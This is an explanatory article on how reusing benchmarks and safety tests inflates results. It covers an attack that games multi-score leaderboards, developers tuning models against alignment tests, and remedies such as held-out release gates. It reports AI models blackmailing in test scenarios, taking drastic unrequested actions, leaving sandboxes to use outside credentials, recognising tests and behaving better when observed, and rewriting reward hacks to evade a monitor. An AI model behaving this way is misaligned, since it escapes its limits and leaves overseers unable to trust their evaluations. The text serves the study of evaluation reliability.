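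On an ordinary Ladder leaderboard, the attacker would rarely learn this, because few classifiers are lucky enough to set a record. With several criteria, the attacker can choose each submission's scores and weighting so that every submission sets a record. They can repeat this as many times as the frontier capacity allows, then combine the lucky classifiers in a majority vote.

The attacker can narrow down the hidden score even if the benchmark publishes only the name of the best model. They can submit a second model with the same scores, except that its small adjustment is a known amount, see which of the two is named best, and repeat this with different amounts.

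Allouah and Duchi use this argument to find how large a test set has to be. Suppose developers submit k models, each of which may depend on earlier feedback, and users may ask for the best score so far under any weighting of d criteria. For a fixed, sufficiently small error and chance of failure, the number of items needed grows in proportion to

log k, for any fixed number of criteria

√k, once d is at least a constant times log k.

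Between these two cases, the number of test items needed for adaptive reuse grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it is on the order of √k. Answering any k adaptive questions with added noise requires about as many items, so with enough criteria, reporting only the best scores no longer gives the evaluator an advantage.

The number of criteria needed to lose that advantage grows slowly with the number of submissions, k. Going from 1,000 submissions to a million doubles log k, so it takes only twice as many criteria to reach the worse rate. The same increase in submissions multiplies √k by about 32.

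The theorem does not give a safe number of criteria for any particular benchmark, because its constants are unspecified. In a simulation with 36 criteria, 2,000 items and 4,096 submissions, the 90th percentile of the error in the reported scores, taken across 1,000 repetitions, was more than four times as large when the weighting changed as it was under one fixed weighting. If everyone uses the same fixed weighting, the problem is the same as for an ordinary single-score leaderboard, however many criteria go into the total.

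### Attacks on four language model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four real benchmarks, which measure abilities such as reasoning and question answering. For each benchmark, they chose two language models that tended to fail on different items. They then made thousands of *routers*, each of which randomly assigned every prompt to one of the two models. They could score every router from the saved results without running either model again.

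They compared two kinds of feedback. With the first, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. With the second, the attacker saw a router's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Economists call the models that pass this test the *Pareto frontier*, and benchmarks often publish it.

After testing all the random routers, the attacker built a final one by majority vote. With the first kind of feedback, the record-setting routers voted on which model should answer each prompt. With the second, the vote was among the published routers whose overall scores beat the average of the two original models. Allouah and Duchi repeated the attack 250 times on each benchmark, each time randomly splitting the items again into reused and fresh ones, with about twice as many fresh ones.

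| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | False winners, overall records only | False winners, Pareto frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 61.2% | 100% |
| Average | | | 48.5% | 95.2% |

The last two columns give the share of trials in which the final router was a false winner when ranked against the genuine models. No final router ranked first on the fresh items.

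The Pareto frontier helped the attacker because it revealed many moderately lucky routers. Suppose the two original models fail on an average of 30% of items and the best genuine model fails on 27%. A router that fails on 29% has had some luck but sets no overall record, so feedback that shows only overall records hides its score. Feedback that shows the Pareto frontier reveals the score unless an earlier submission beats the router's combination of scores. On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw about two of the roughly 32,800 random routers with record-only feedback, and about 1,000 with Pareto frontier feedback.

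On HELM Lite, random routers almost never set an overall record, so the attacker usually had nothing to combine. On other benchmarks, overall records alone often produced a false winner, because the luckiest of thousands of routers can win by chance when there are only a few hundred or a thousand items.

The richer feedback made the final routers look better without improving them. On HELM Capabilities, their average rank on the reused items was 1.3 with the Pareto frontier and 3.2 with overall records, but on the fresh items it was about 5.7 with either.

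Several features of the experiment favoured the attacker. All four reused sets had far fewer than the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggested for reasonable protection. The two models in each pair also made different errors, which gave the routers more chance differences to exploit than successive versions of one model probably would. Three of the four attacks used 32,768 submissions, although the LiveBench attack needed only 2,048.

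Allouah and Duchi stress that these were deliberate attacks and that the weakness may rarely arise in ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided later models and check whether the gains persisted on fresh items. The explanations for the reassuring single-score results, such as the similarity of the tested models, may also apply to benchmarks with several scores. Frontier capacity could also be small in practice. For example, if models that deceive users less also tend to resist jailbreaks better, few models will be best under one weighting and not another.

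However, the result weakens the explanation that researchers unintentionally follow something like the Ladder. When a benchmark reports many scores, researchers can find far more clear improvements to build on, and some of them will be due to luck.

### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi's remedy, the *Frontier Ladder*, keeps a list of the best sets of scores so far. When a developer submits a model, the evaluator finds the weighting under which the model most improves on everything in the list. If that improvement is below a noisy threshold, the list stays the same. Otherwise the evaluator adds random noise to the model's score on each criterion and puts the noisy scores in the list. Anyone who asks about a weighting receives the best score in the list under that weighting.

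The evaluator has to check every allowed weighting, not just the one the current user asked about. Suppose the first model never deceives users but refuses every harmless request, and the second always deceives them but never refuses. The second model is no improvement for a user who cares only about deception. But if the evaluator discards its scores for that reason, the next user, who cares only about refusals, will get a badly wrong answer.

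The noise limits how much each update reveals, and frontier capacity limits the number of updates. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the proof requires about

(√(dL) + log k) / ε²

items, where ε is the target error and L is the cap on updates.

Reducing the Frontier Ladder's error takes more test items as the number of criteria grows. With one criterion, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many items. This is the same factor as for the earlier method in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, which added noise to the original Ladder and improved on its factor of eight. With six criteria, halving the error multiplies the proven bound on the number of items by about 32.

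In evaluations of ordinary size, the cap on updates may not limit anything. In the proof, improvements as small as one-fortieth of the target error have to count, which is an eighth of a point if the target is five points. With two criteria, at least 1,600 such improvements are possible, so a developer with 1,000 submissions could trigger an update every time. When frontier capacity is this large, the evaluator can instead use a general method for adaptive questions, which needs a number of test items proportional to √k.

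Allouah and Duchi tested a simplified version of the remedy, without noise. It revealed a model's scores only if the model beat all earlier submissions by a set margin under at least one weighting of the scores. With a margin of half a point, the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities fell from 93.2% to 66.8%. When only records in the overall score counted, the rate with the same margin was 8.4%. Larger margins reduced false winners further but also hid real improvements, so the published best scores eventually became less accurate as the margin grew.

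### Improving one safety score at a time

A developer might work on jailbreaks first, then deception, then needless refusals, and compare models on only one of these at a time. The allowed weightings then each put all the weight on a single criterion, and the frontier capacity for margin γ is only

1 + d × ⌊1/γ⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Each failure rate can fall by γ at most 1/γ times before it reaches zero. With 30 criteria and a margin of five points, the capacity is 601. It grows in proportion to the number of criteria, not exponentially.

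In Allouah and Duchi's theory, this restriction greatly reduces the penalty for adaptive reuse. For 1,000 submissions, the lower bound on that penalty would reach √k only at roughly 1,000 criteria, compared with about seven if every weighting were allowed (ignoring constants in both cases).

The saving depends on what the evaluator reveals. A developer who sees every score for every submission can calculate any weighted total, so intending to work on one score at a time provides no protection. Even for a single criterion, the evaluator must publish only scores that clearly beat the previous best, because exact scores for every submission would allow the original majority-vote attack.

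Safety developers also have reasons to look at several scores together. After its GPT-6.2 models became less resistant to jailbreaks, OpenAI adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, according to the highlights Mowshowitz lists. A change like that could make a model refuse more harmless requests, so a developer would want to check both jailbreak resistance and refusals of harmless requests before keeping it. A developer who sees the results before deciding how many extra refusals to accept is in effect choosing a new weighting of the scores to suit those test items.

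Developers could instead agree on a few weightings before testing begins. Five fixed weightings allow at most five times as many clear improvements as one, however many criteria they combine. However, Allouah and Duchi point out that some users would then be unable to compare models on the tasks that matter to them.

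## Iterating against safety tests before release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests many versions for deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour, and changes the training when a version does badly. The public sees the results of the version that finally did well. Some of that version's good behaviour may be limited to the scenarios the developer kept using.

The argument that published safety results are inflated has four premises:

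1. The developer runs the same items on successive versions of the model.
2. The results influence what the developer changes.
3. Part of each result is specific to those items and would not carry over to fresh ones.
4. The final claim about safety rests on the same items.

If all four premises are true, the published failure rate will tend to be too low. The size of the error depends on how far each premise holds. It should be smaller for a developer who looks at the results twice than for one who adjusts the training every week for six months. The conclusion may not follow if even one premise is false, as when a developer tunes a model on one set of scenarios and bases its safety claim on another.

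### Fixed scenarios and searches for bad behaviour

In 2025 a critic made a version of this argument about Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, the safety report published with those models. Anthropic had described running the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. The critic inferred an unstated stopping rule of training until a snapshot passed enough of the tests and then releasing it. Any model released under such a rule will pass most of the tests, so passing them is weak evidence that it is safe.

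The critic described two kinds of bad model that could pass the safety tests. One behaves well only in the situations the developer tests. The other can detect when it is being tested and hides its aims until release. The critic doubted that Claude Opus 4 was the second kind, but objected that a deceptive model would have produced results much like those in the system card.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early snapshot and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, but did not test the released version. Anthropic expected the released version to do better. The critic found this expectation unsurprising, since Anthropic had kept adjusting the model until it looked better on the company's own tests.

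A co-author of the system card replied that the critic had misunderstood the process. The assessment relied mostly on adaptive search, in which people and automated tools keep trying new inputs until the model misbehaves. The assessors used it to discover that Opus 4 sometimes took drastic action on its own initiative, and never wrote a fixed set of scenarios for that behaviour.

If each search produces new scenarios, a model cannot benefit from having been lucky on the old ones. But the co-author conceded that this only moves the concern "one level up". Developers could keep adjusting a model until their best search techniques stopped finding misbehaviour, and many of the same problems would follow, though somewhat later.

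Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of situations that involve money and 4% of those that involve a colleague's mistake. An automated investigator tests the model in conversations, 95% of which involve money and 5% a colleague's mistake. The developer fixes every failure found in the money conversations, and the measured failure rate falls from 4% to 0.2%. If the two situations are equally common in real use, the true rate is 2%, ten times the measured rate. Running the investigator again would produce new conversations but the same low rate, because most of them would still involve money.

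An investigator with different habits would be a better check. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran about 2,600 automated investigations using two models, Mythos Preview and a version of Opus 4.7 that rarely refuses requests. Both were newer than the investigators available for Claude 4, but Anthropic made them as well as Opus 4.8, so all three may have had similar blind spots. Outside evaluators ran similar audits with fewer scenarios.

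Fixed tests also remain in use. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deployment, partly to decide which behaviours to address. The first two premises are therefore true of some of a developer's evidence and only partly true of the rest.

### How Anthropic uses the results

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Claude Mythos Preview, gives the most detailed account of how a developer responds to its safety tests. Anthropic calls it *Goodharting* when a model learns to do well on an evaluation in a narrow way, so that the result does not reflect its behaviour in comparable situations. The term covers contamination and adaptive overfitting. Anthropic expects adaptive overfitting when researchers frequently iterate against an evaluation and have many possible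 changes to choose from.

Anthropic uses canary strings, distinctive markers that identify test files, to keep public test sets out of its training data. It also avoided building close copies of its alignment evaluations for training. OpenAI's prompt injection tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking were less separate from training.

To limit adaptive overfitting, Anthropic separates its evidence into three parts, much like the training, validation and test sets in machine learning. Audits and monitoring serve as the test set, and researchers do not iterate against them while developing a fix. When an audit reveals a problem, researchers write a small, unchanging evaluation that reproduces it and test possible fixes on that. The training data for the fix comes from a third source.

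The fix depends on the problem. If a model refuses too many harmless requests, Anthropic adds examples of the right behaviour in similar situations. If a model has found a way to cheat on a training task, Anthropic repairs the task. For subtler problems, researchers look for the cause first. When one model refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, they traced the problem to an imbalance in other training data, which had taught the model to refuse prompts written in a certain style. They corrected the imbalance without training the model on safety research requests.

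Blackmail took longer to fix. A researcher who co-wrote the Claude 4 system card explained that Anthropic had not specifically tried to stop Opus 4 from blackmailing people in test scenarios, because nobody understood why it did so. The only option at the time was to train it on more scenarios like those in the test, which Anthropic considered too narrow. The company later spent several months developing a fix that used data very different from the evaluation. It has deliberately not tried to change some other behaviours, including whistleblowing, because it has not studied their causes closely enough.

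These practices matter mainly for the third premise. A fix that addresses the cause of a behaviour should also work on scenarios nobody has written, whereas training on scenarios similar to the test's may help only with scenarios of that kind. Studies of ordinary benchmarks have usually found little overfitting, but they mostly examined researchers choosing between model designs and settings. Adding training data about a particular behaviour changes a score more directly, so those studies may understate the risk of overfitting here.

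Anthropic's test set is also not completely separate from development. Anthropic acknowledges that its audit and monitoring results influence training indirectly, and later versions face the same kinds of audit. Suppose an audit covered 30 behaviours and told the developer only whether each was a problem. After responding to three such audits before release, the developer would have received 90 yes-or-no answers. By the description-length argument, it would then need about 36,700 test items to guarantee that any one measured failure rate was within three percentage points of the true rate. In practice, researchers also read the transcripts, which reveal far more than 90 bits, so this guarantee would not apply.

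Even insiders can find it difficult to say which results influenced which changes. A co-author of the Claude 4 system card first wrote that Anthropic had not tried to reduce Opus 4's drastic actions, then corrected this. Anthropic had used some countermeasure, though the co-author doubted that it had much effect.

Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour came to light when Anthropic's staff used early versions for real work, not in the evaluation suite. Anthropic then added training tasks that tempted the model to give itself extra permissions, delete things it shouldn't or go beyond what the user had asked, and penalised it for doing so. Researchers designed these tasks to differ from the evaluations and did not check them against any evaluation along the way. So if the model's evaluation scores then improved, it had probably learned something that applied beyond the training tasks.

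Anthropic concluded that the risk of Goodharting was low for Mythos Preview. Its precautions make this plausible, but the conclusion rests on a description of the process, not on a measured difference in the model's behavior between familiar and new scenarios.

Training can also make a test less reliable, even if the developer never used that test during development. Because of a technical error, the code that rewarded Mythos Preview had access to the model's written reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write whatever looks acceptable, which would make the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic does not know how much the error affected the model. The same error occurred in training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so comparing Mythos Preview with either of them might not reveal the effect.

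### What the safety claim rests on

The Claude 4 system card's co-author also disputed the fourth premise, arguing that the alignment assessment was never meant to show that Opus 4 was safe to release. The case for releasing it would have relied mainly on the model's limited abilities, since Anthropic believed Opus 4 could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Inflated alignment scores would have done little to weaken that case.

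This argument gets weaker as models improve. By April 2026, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview might be able to carry out every task in the dangerous scenarios the company was considering, given enough computing power, no monitoring and the chance to retry. Anthropic therefore relied mostly on evidence that the model was unlikely to attempt these tasks, could not reliably hide its attempts and would face effective monitoring. Overfitting to alignment tests matters more for a model like this than for Opus 4.

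Even so, those tests are only part of Anthropic's case that its models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across many situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four arguments, one of which is the alignment assessment. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, and how Anthropic trained the models being assessed.

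Outside evidence can also change the conclusion. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that such risk ratings ultimately depend on judgement, because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides whether a new model has crossed a threshold. If so, nobody can calculate how much an inflated test score affects the final rating.

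### Selecting models and training them to pass

How much reuse weakens a test also depends on what the developer does when a model fails. Suppose a developer has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an *aligned* model, meaning one that reliably behaves as intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 candidates, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, but so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has only a 50% chance of being aligned.

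The general formula uses odds:

odds after passing = odds before × P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned).

In this example, the odds start at 1 to 9, and passing multiplies them by nine, which makes them even, or 50%. If the model also passes a second test that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors, the odds become 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second test makes exactly the same errors as the first, the chance stays at 50%. The table shows the cases in between.

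| Correlation between the tests' errors | Chance that a model passing both is aligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 56% |
| 1 | 50% |

Even a correlation of 0.25 between two tests' errors removes about 40% of the benefit of the second test. Two audits that use investigator models from the same family could easily have errors this correlated.

The calculation assumes that the developer discards every model that fails and starts again with an unrelated idea. On average, the developer would need between five and six candidates to find one that passes a single test and about 11 to find one that passes two independent tests, but few developers could afford to discard ten finished frontier models.

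Suppose the developer instead trains each failed model until it passes. If this teaches the models only how to pass, all 100 candidates will pass but only 10 will be aligned, so the test will no longer help identify the aligned ones. Some alignment researchers conclude that developers should use misalignment tests to choose between models, but never to train them.

One published objection to this example is that training on a test can also make models better. In the formula, such training may make passing less informative but raise the prior odds that a model is aligned. The test in the example catches 81 misaligned models. If further training corrects 41 of them and teaches the other 40 only to pass, 51 of the 100 candidates will be aligned, which is slightly better than the 50% from selection, and the developer doesn't have to discard any models.

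The objection is correct, but every model would pass whether training had corrected 41 models or none, so the developer would need a different test to find out which had happened. Developers therefore have good reason to keep at least one test out of training, even if training on the others is worthwhile. The response also suggests using a good test on trial runs to learn which training methods work, instead of waiting for a finished model to pass.

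A developer's ideas are also related, which the example ignores. The same people devise them, and nearly all of them may fail for the same reason. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 19% or 1% of its ideas work, for an average of 10%. If the first candidate passes, it still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If nine candidates fail and the tenth passes, the tenth has only about a 28% chance, because the nine failures make the 1% rate more likely. Readers who see only the results for the model that passed would not know to lower their estimate.

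Real development falls somewhere between selection and training. After a failure, developers use what they learned to decide what to try next. The more detail about the failure they use, the more the process resembles training on the test.

One of Anthropic's experiments shows roughly how much this kind of feedback can weaken a safety check. It tested a monitor for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing a task properly. Researchers took examples that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. With one attempt, the model reduced detection rates by 1 to 60%, but the monitor still rated every hack as a severe issue. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, the monitor failed to rate about 40% of the hacks as severe.

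The second condition allowed both more attempts and more feedback, so the experiment does not separate their effects. Anthropic considers this condition unrealistically harsh because the company does not train its models against the monitor. But a developer who trained models against the monitor, even indirectly, could not rely on its good performance in the one-attempt condition.

### Sandbox escapes in three Claude models

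A recent comparison shows how hard it can be to explain a better score. A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The result also matters for ordinary users because the widely available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

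The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to mean much. With 1,000 unrelated scenarios for each model, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points. A 0.2-point gap would need about 60,000 scenarios per model to reach 1.96 standard errors, though a paired analysis could need fewer.

Neither chance nor picking the luckiest of several versions could explain a drop from 39% to 3.1%, even with only 100 scenarios per model. If a developer tested 20 versions with a true failure rate of 39% on 1,000 scenarios, the best would typically score about 36%. If the scenarios and scoring stayed the same, Mythos 5.2 must respond to these scenarios differently from Mythos 5.

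The test was probably Siren, which O'Rahilly and Kaviani described two weeks after the model's release. Siren gives an agent a routine task in an insecure sandbox and places something outside that would help it finish. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that recent Claude models still leave the sandbox in roughly 20 to 33% of these scenarios, but once out they misbehave much less often than their predecessors. If the 3.1% comes from this test, it probably counts misbehavior after the model leaves the sandbox, so Mythos 5.2 may leave much more often than the figure suggests.

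Small changes to a scenario can also have a large effect. O'Rahilly and Kaviani reduced the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96% with several simple measures, including describing the sandbox and its rules to the model. A reduction of that size would lower a rate of one in three to about 1%. A comparison between two models therefore means little unless both received the same instructions.

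They also used Siren to test and tune *auto mode*, a safeguard that checks an agent's actions before they run. Scenarios used to tune auto mode cannot give an independent estimate of how well it works.

There are several possible explanations for the lower rate in Mythos 5.2, and they predict different results on other tests.

| Explanation | Fresh scenarios of the same kind | Different kinds of scenario | Real use |
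|---|---|---|---|
| The model generally respects limits | Low failure rate | Low | Low |
| It does well only on these particular items | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| It learned how to behave in this kind of scenario | Low | Higher | Higher in unfamiliar situations |
| It recognises tests and behaves better in them | Low | Low if it recognises them too | Higher |

Only the second explanation is adaptive overfitting or contamination. Fresh scenarios of the same kind would expose it but would not distinguish among the other three. The low rate for Opus 5.5 does not show which explanation is correct either. If Anthropic trained both models on similar data, the same cause may have lowered the rate in both.

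Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic did not design this test, so the high rate for Mythos 5 was probably not just an artifact of the company's own scenarios.

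A similar outside test could show whether the improvement in Mythos 5.2 is general. Nine runs in 43 is a rate of 21%. If the rate fell in the same proportion as in the weakened sandbox, it would be below 2%, and 43 runs would probably produce at most one incident. If it were still 21%, the chance of seeing one or none would be only about 1 in 2,000.

Rerunning the original challenge would be less useful. Anthropic has studied the transcripts of the incident closely, and anything it learned may have influenced later training. The institute also no longer allows internet access by default in these tests. Evaluators would need a new challenge that offered a similar temptation without putting outsiders at risk.

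### Models that recognise a test

A model can recognise a test the first time anyone runs it, before developers have any results to act on. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic said this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

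Let q be the share of test scenarios that a model recognises, r1 its failure rate when it recognises a test, and r2 its failure rate when it does not. Then

measured failure rate = q × r1 + (1 − q) × r2.

Suppose a model recognises 96% of scenarios as tests and fails in 2% of those, but fails in 30% of the scenarios it takes to be real. Its measured failure rate is 3.1%, the same as that of a model that fails in 3.1% of scenarios whether or not it recognises them. In real use, the first model would fail about ten times as often as the second, assuming it rarely mistakes real work for a test.

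This is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2. The institute's figure comes from a different test, and a model that considers whether it is being evaluated may not believe that it is, or may not change its behaviour. A model might also behave worse if it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. But when a model recognises nearly every scenario as a test, the measured rate is very weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

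New scenarios of the same kind do not solve this problem, because the model will recognise about the same proportion of them. Writing ten times as many would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Repeated selection can make the problem worse. Suppose two versions of a model both misbehave in 20% of real situations and 20% of the test scenarios they don't recognise, but never when they recognise a test. If one recognises 10% of the test scenarios and the other 60%, their measured failure rates are 18% and 8%. A developer who chooses the version with the lower rate would therefore choose the one that is better at recognising tests. This can happen even if the developer doesn't train on the scenarios or intend to reward recognition.

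Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.8's internal representations of being evaluated, the model showed moderate increases in unprompted deception, cooperation with misuse and omission of important information. As a check, Anthropic also suppressed patterns that should have been unrelated to evaluation. Suppressing one of these reduced the model's talk of being tested about as much as suppressing the evaluation representations did. Some of the changes in behaviour may therefore have come from disturbing the model's internal processing in general.

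How often a model recognizes that it is being evaluated also depends on the test. The UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated in 26.3% of cases in one sabotage test but 1.2% in another, which asked it to continue work already under way. When asked directly, the model could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7.

Evaluators could compare a model's failure rate in scenarios where it voices suspicion of being tested with its rate in the rest. If a model voiced suspicion in 960 of 1,000 scenarios, a 30% failure rate in the other 40 would produce about 12 failures, while a 3.1% rate would produce about one. However, those 40 scenarios might differ in other ways, such as being less tempting.

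A model may also suspect a test without mentioning it. During Opus 4.8's training, Anthropic found that the model openly reasoned about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's purpose in about 0.1% of episodes. Its internal activity showed signs of similar reasoning in about 0.5% of the episodes Anthropic sampled, though some of those cases were harmless. Anthropic's August risk assessment lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

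## Designing safety evaluations that can be reused

New scenarios of the same kind could test only one of the four explanations for Mythos 5.2's low failure rate in the sandbox. Other remedies for reuse also address one problem each. Rerunning the old model corrects a baseline that was skewed by chance but does not detect contamination. Keeping items secret stops developers from training on them but does not make the scenarios more varied.

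| Fault | Remedy | What the remedy does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline's stored answers were unlucky | New baseline runs | Luck in the choice of items, grader bias |
| Two comparisons share a baseline or items, but nobody acted on the first result | A corrected threshold | Systematic errors, adaptive reuse |
| The model suits these particular items, through luck, tuning or contamination | New items from the same population | Narrow scenarios, test recognition |
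| The items cover too few kinds of situation | Items of a new kind | Adaptive reuse, once developers see the results |
| Developers will act on future scores | Limited feedback | Contamination, tuning that has already happened |
| The safety claim rests on tests that guided development | A held-out release gate | Narrow scenarios, test recognition |

Correcting the threshold is the easiest remedy because it needs no new data. With the illustrative variances used earlier for AI models, a developer who reruns a new model once on the same items and compares it with the same stored baseline answers needs a z-score of about 3.1, instead of 1.96, to confirm the first result. This higher threshold is valid only if the developer changed nothing after the first comparison.

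If developers have already tuned their models against a test for six months, the evaluator needs to replace the items before limiting feedback, because hiding the scores will not undo that tuning. Limiting feedback can then keep the new items useful for longer.

### The release gate and the retest problem

A *release gate* is a test of the final model whose result decides whether the developer releases it. The gate is held out if its items and results played no part in development. Passing a held-out gate on the first attempt is clean evidence of how the model performs on the population of items the gate was drawn from. If the model fails and the developer uses the result to revise it, the gate is no longer held out for the revised model.

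Suppose a model fails 12 of a gate's 1,000 scenarios. The developer reads the 12 transcripts, trains the model on those situations and runs the gate again, and the model passes every scenario. If it learned nothing beyond those 12 situations, it would still fail about 12 of 1,000 new scenarios. The developer has used the gate for feedback, like any other development test. The critic who wanted Anthropic to use held-out gates for Claude 4 acknowledged this problem and suggested that some tests could at least give feedback much less often.

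One solution is to keep fresh items in reserve. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent items without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The 95% upper confidence bound on a model's failure rate is about 0.3% if it fails none of 1,000 items, and about 0.1% if it fails none of 3,000. A developer with 3,000 items could split them into three equal blocks, using one for the first test and saving two for retests, but the bound from each test would be three times looser than if all the items were used at once.

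Each retest also gives an unsafe model another chance to pass by luck. A model with a failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing one block. If two rounds of repairs don't change that rate, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of the three blocks. To keep the total chance at 5%, the evaluator can divide it equally among the three attempts, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to about 0.41%.

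An evaluator can get more use out of the same items by limiting feedback. Suppose the evaluator uses all 3,000 items every time, keeps them secret and tells the developer only whether the model passed. When the developer builds the third model, all they have learned about the items is that the first two models failed. By the description-length argument, the evaluator has to allow for only three models, and the bound is ln(60)/3,000, or about 0.14%.

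Developers may object that "fail" doesn't show them what to repair. The evaluator could also name the worst of 12 categories of behaviour, which would allow 12 possible histories of feedback before the second attempt and 144 before the third.

| Use of 3,000 items | What the developer learns from a failure | Bound if the last allowed attempt has no failures |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, all items | Everything, but no retest | 0.10% |
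| Three attempts, all items each time | Only that the model failed | 0.14% |
| Three attempts, all items each time | The worst of 12 categories | 0.30% |
| Three attempts, a new block each time | Every transcript from the used block | 0.41% |

These bounds hold only if the evaluator fixes the number of attempts in advance and the items are independent. If the 3,000 scenarios came from only 150 templates, the bound for a single attempt could be as loose as 2%.

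Allowing no failures would make retests common even for fairly safe models. A model that fails in one of every 1,000 situations has only a 37% chance of passing a block of 1,000 items. A single 3,000-item test that allows up to three failures would pass that model 65% of the time. The larger test would also pass a model with a 0.3% failure rate only 2% of the time, compared with 5% for the 1,000-item block. Splitting the items into blocks therefore makes sense only if the developer expects to need transcripts from a failed attempt.

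### Practice and hidden prompts in AILuminate

AILuminate, the nonprofit MLCommons's safety benchmark for chatbots, already uses separate prompts for practice and testing. Its first version has 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 categories of hazard (MLCommons, 2026). MLCommons publishes 12,000 practice prompts per language and keeps another 12,000 for the official test. Its suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as one test required, and MLCommons then divided them between the two sets.

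The practice and official prompts have the same origin, so the difference between a model's scores on them is a fairly direct measure of overfitting to the practice prompts. Both sets are large enough to measure this well. If a model had a 5% failure rate and the prompts were independent, a gap of about 0.6 percentage points would exceed 1.96 standard errors. Publishing this gap for each model would take MLCommons almost no effort.

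Even a hidden test set becomes less useful over time. MLCommons cites BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmark quality, under which 26 AI benchmarks had a median longevity score of 5 out of 100. AILuminate scored 75, but MLCommons expects it to degrade too. In April 2026, MLCommons announced a system for continuously replacing prompts and planned to build the first parts that year. It will retire prompts that no longer distinguish between models, that nearly every model passes, or that duplicate other prompts.

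Replacing prompts that models always pass keeps a benchmark useful for comparing models, but it can change what a failure rate means. Suppose a model fails 2% of 12,000 prompts. MLCommons then retires 4,000 prompts that the model always passes and replaces them with prompts it fails 5% of the time. The model's failure rate rises to 3.7%, although the model has not changed. MLCommons plans to recalculate the spread of difficulty and the coverage of each hazard after every replacement, which should reduce such jumps. Someone who wants to know how often a chatbot misbehaves in ordinary use would still need prompts chosen for how common they are, even if those prompts don't distinguish between models.

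Testing a model with private prompts also usually means sending them to the developer's servers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes an alternative that Google tried with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and two other groups. The groups tested a Gemini Flash Lite model inside a sealed computing environment that hid the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators.

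A sealed environment would work well for a gate that returns only "pass" or "fail", because the developer could not recover the test items from its own records. The environment does not limit feedback by itself, so the evaluator would still have to avoid returning exact scores for every version.

### Public and hidden scores in capability benchmarks

Several mathematics and programming benchmarks also hold items back, and some have published scores for both the held-out items and the rest. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created with OpenAI's funding. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it first commissioned and agreed to a holdout of 50 whose solutions it would not receive.

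When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 but solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, the hardest tier, it had 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions, and had not seen the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* gives the same comparison for an earlier model, GPT-5.2 Pro.

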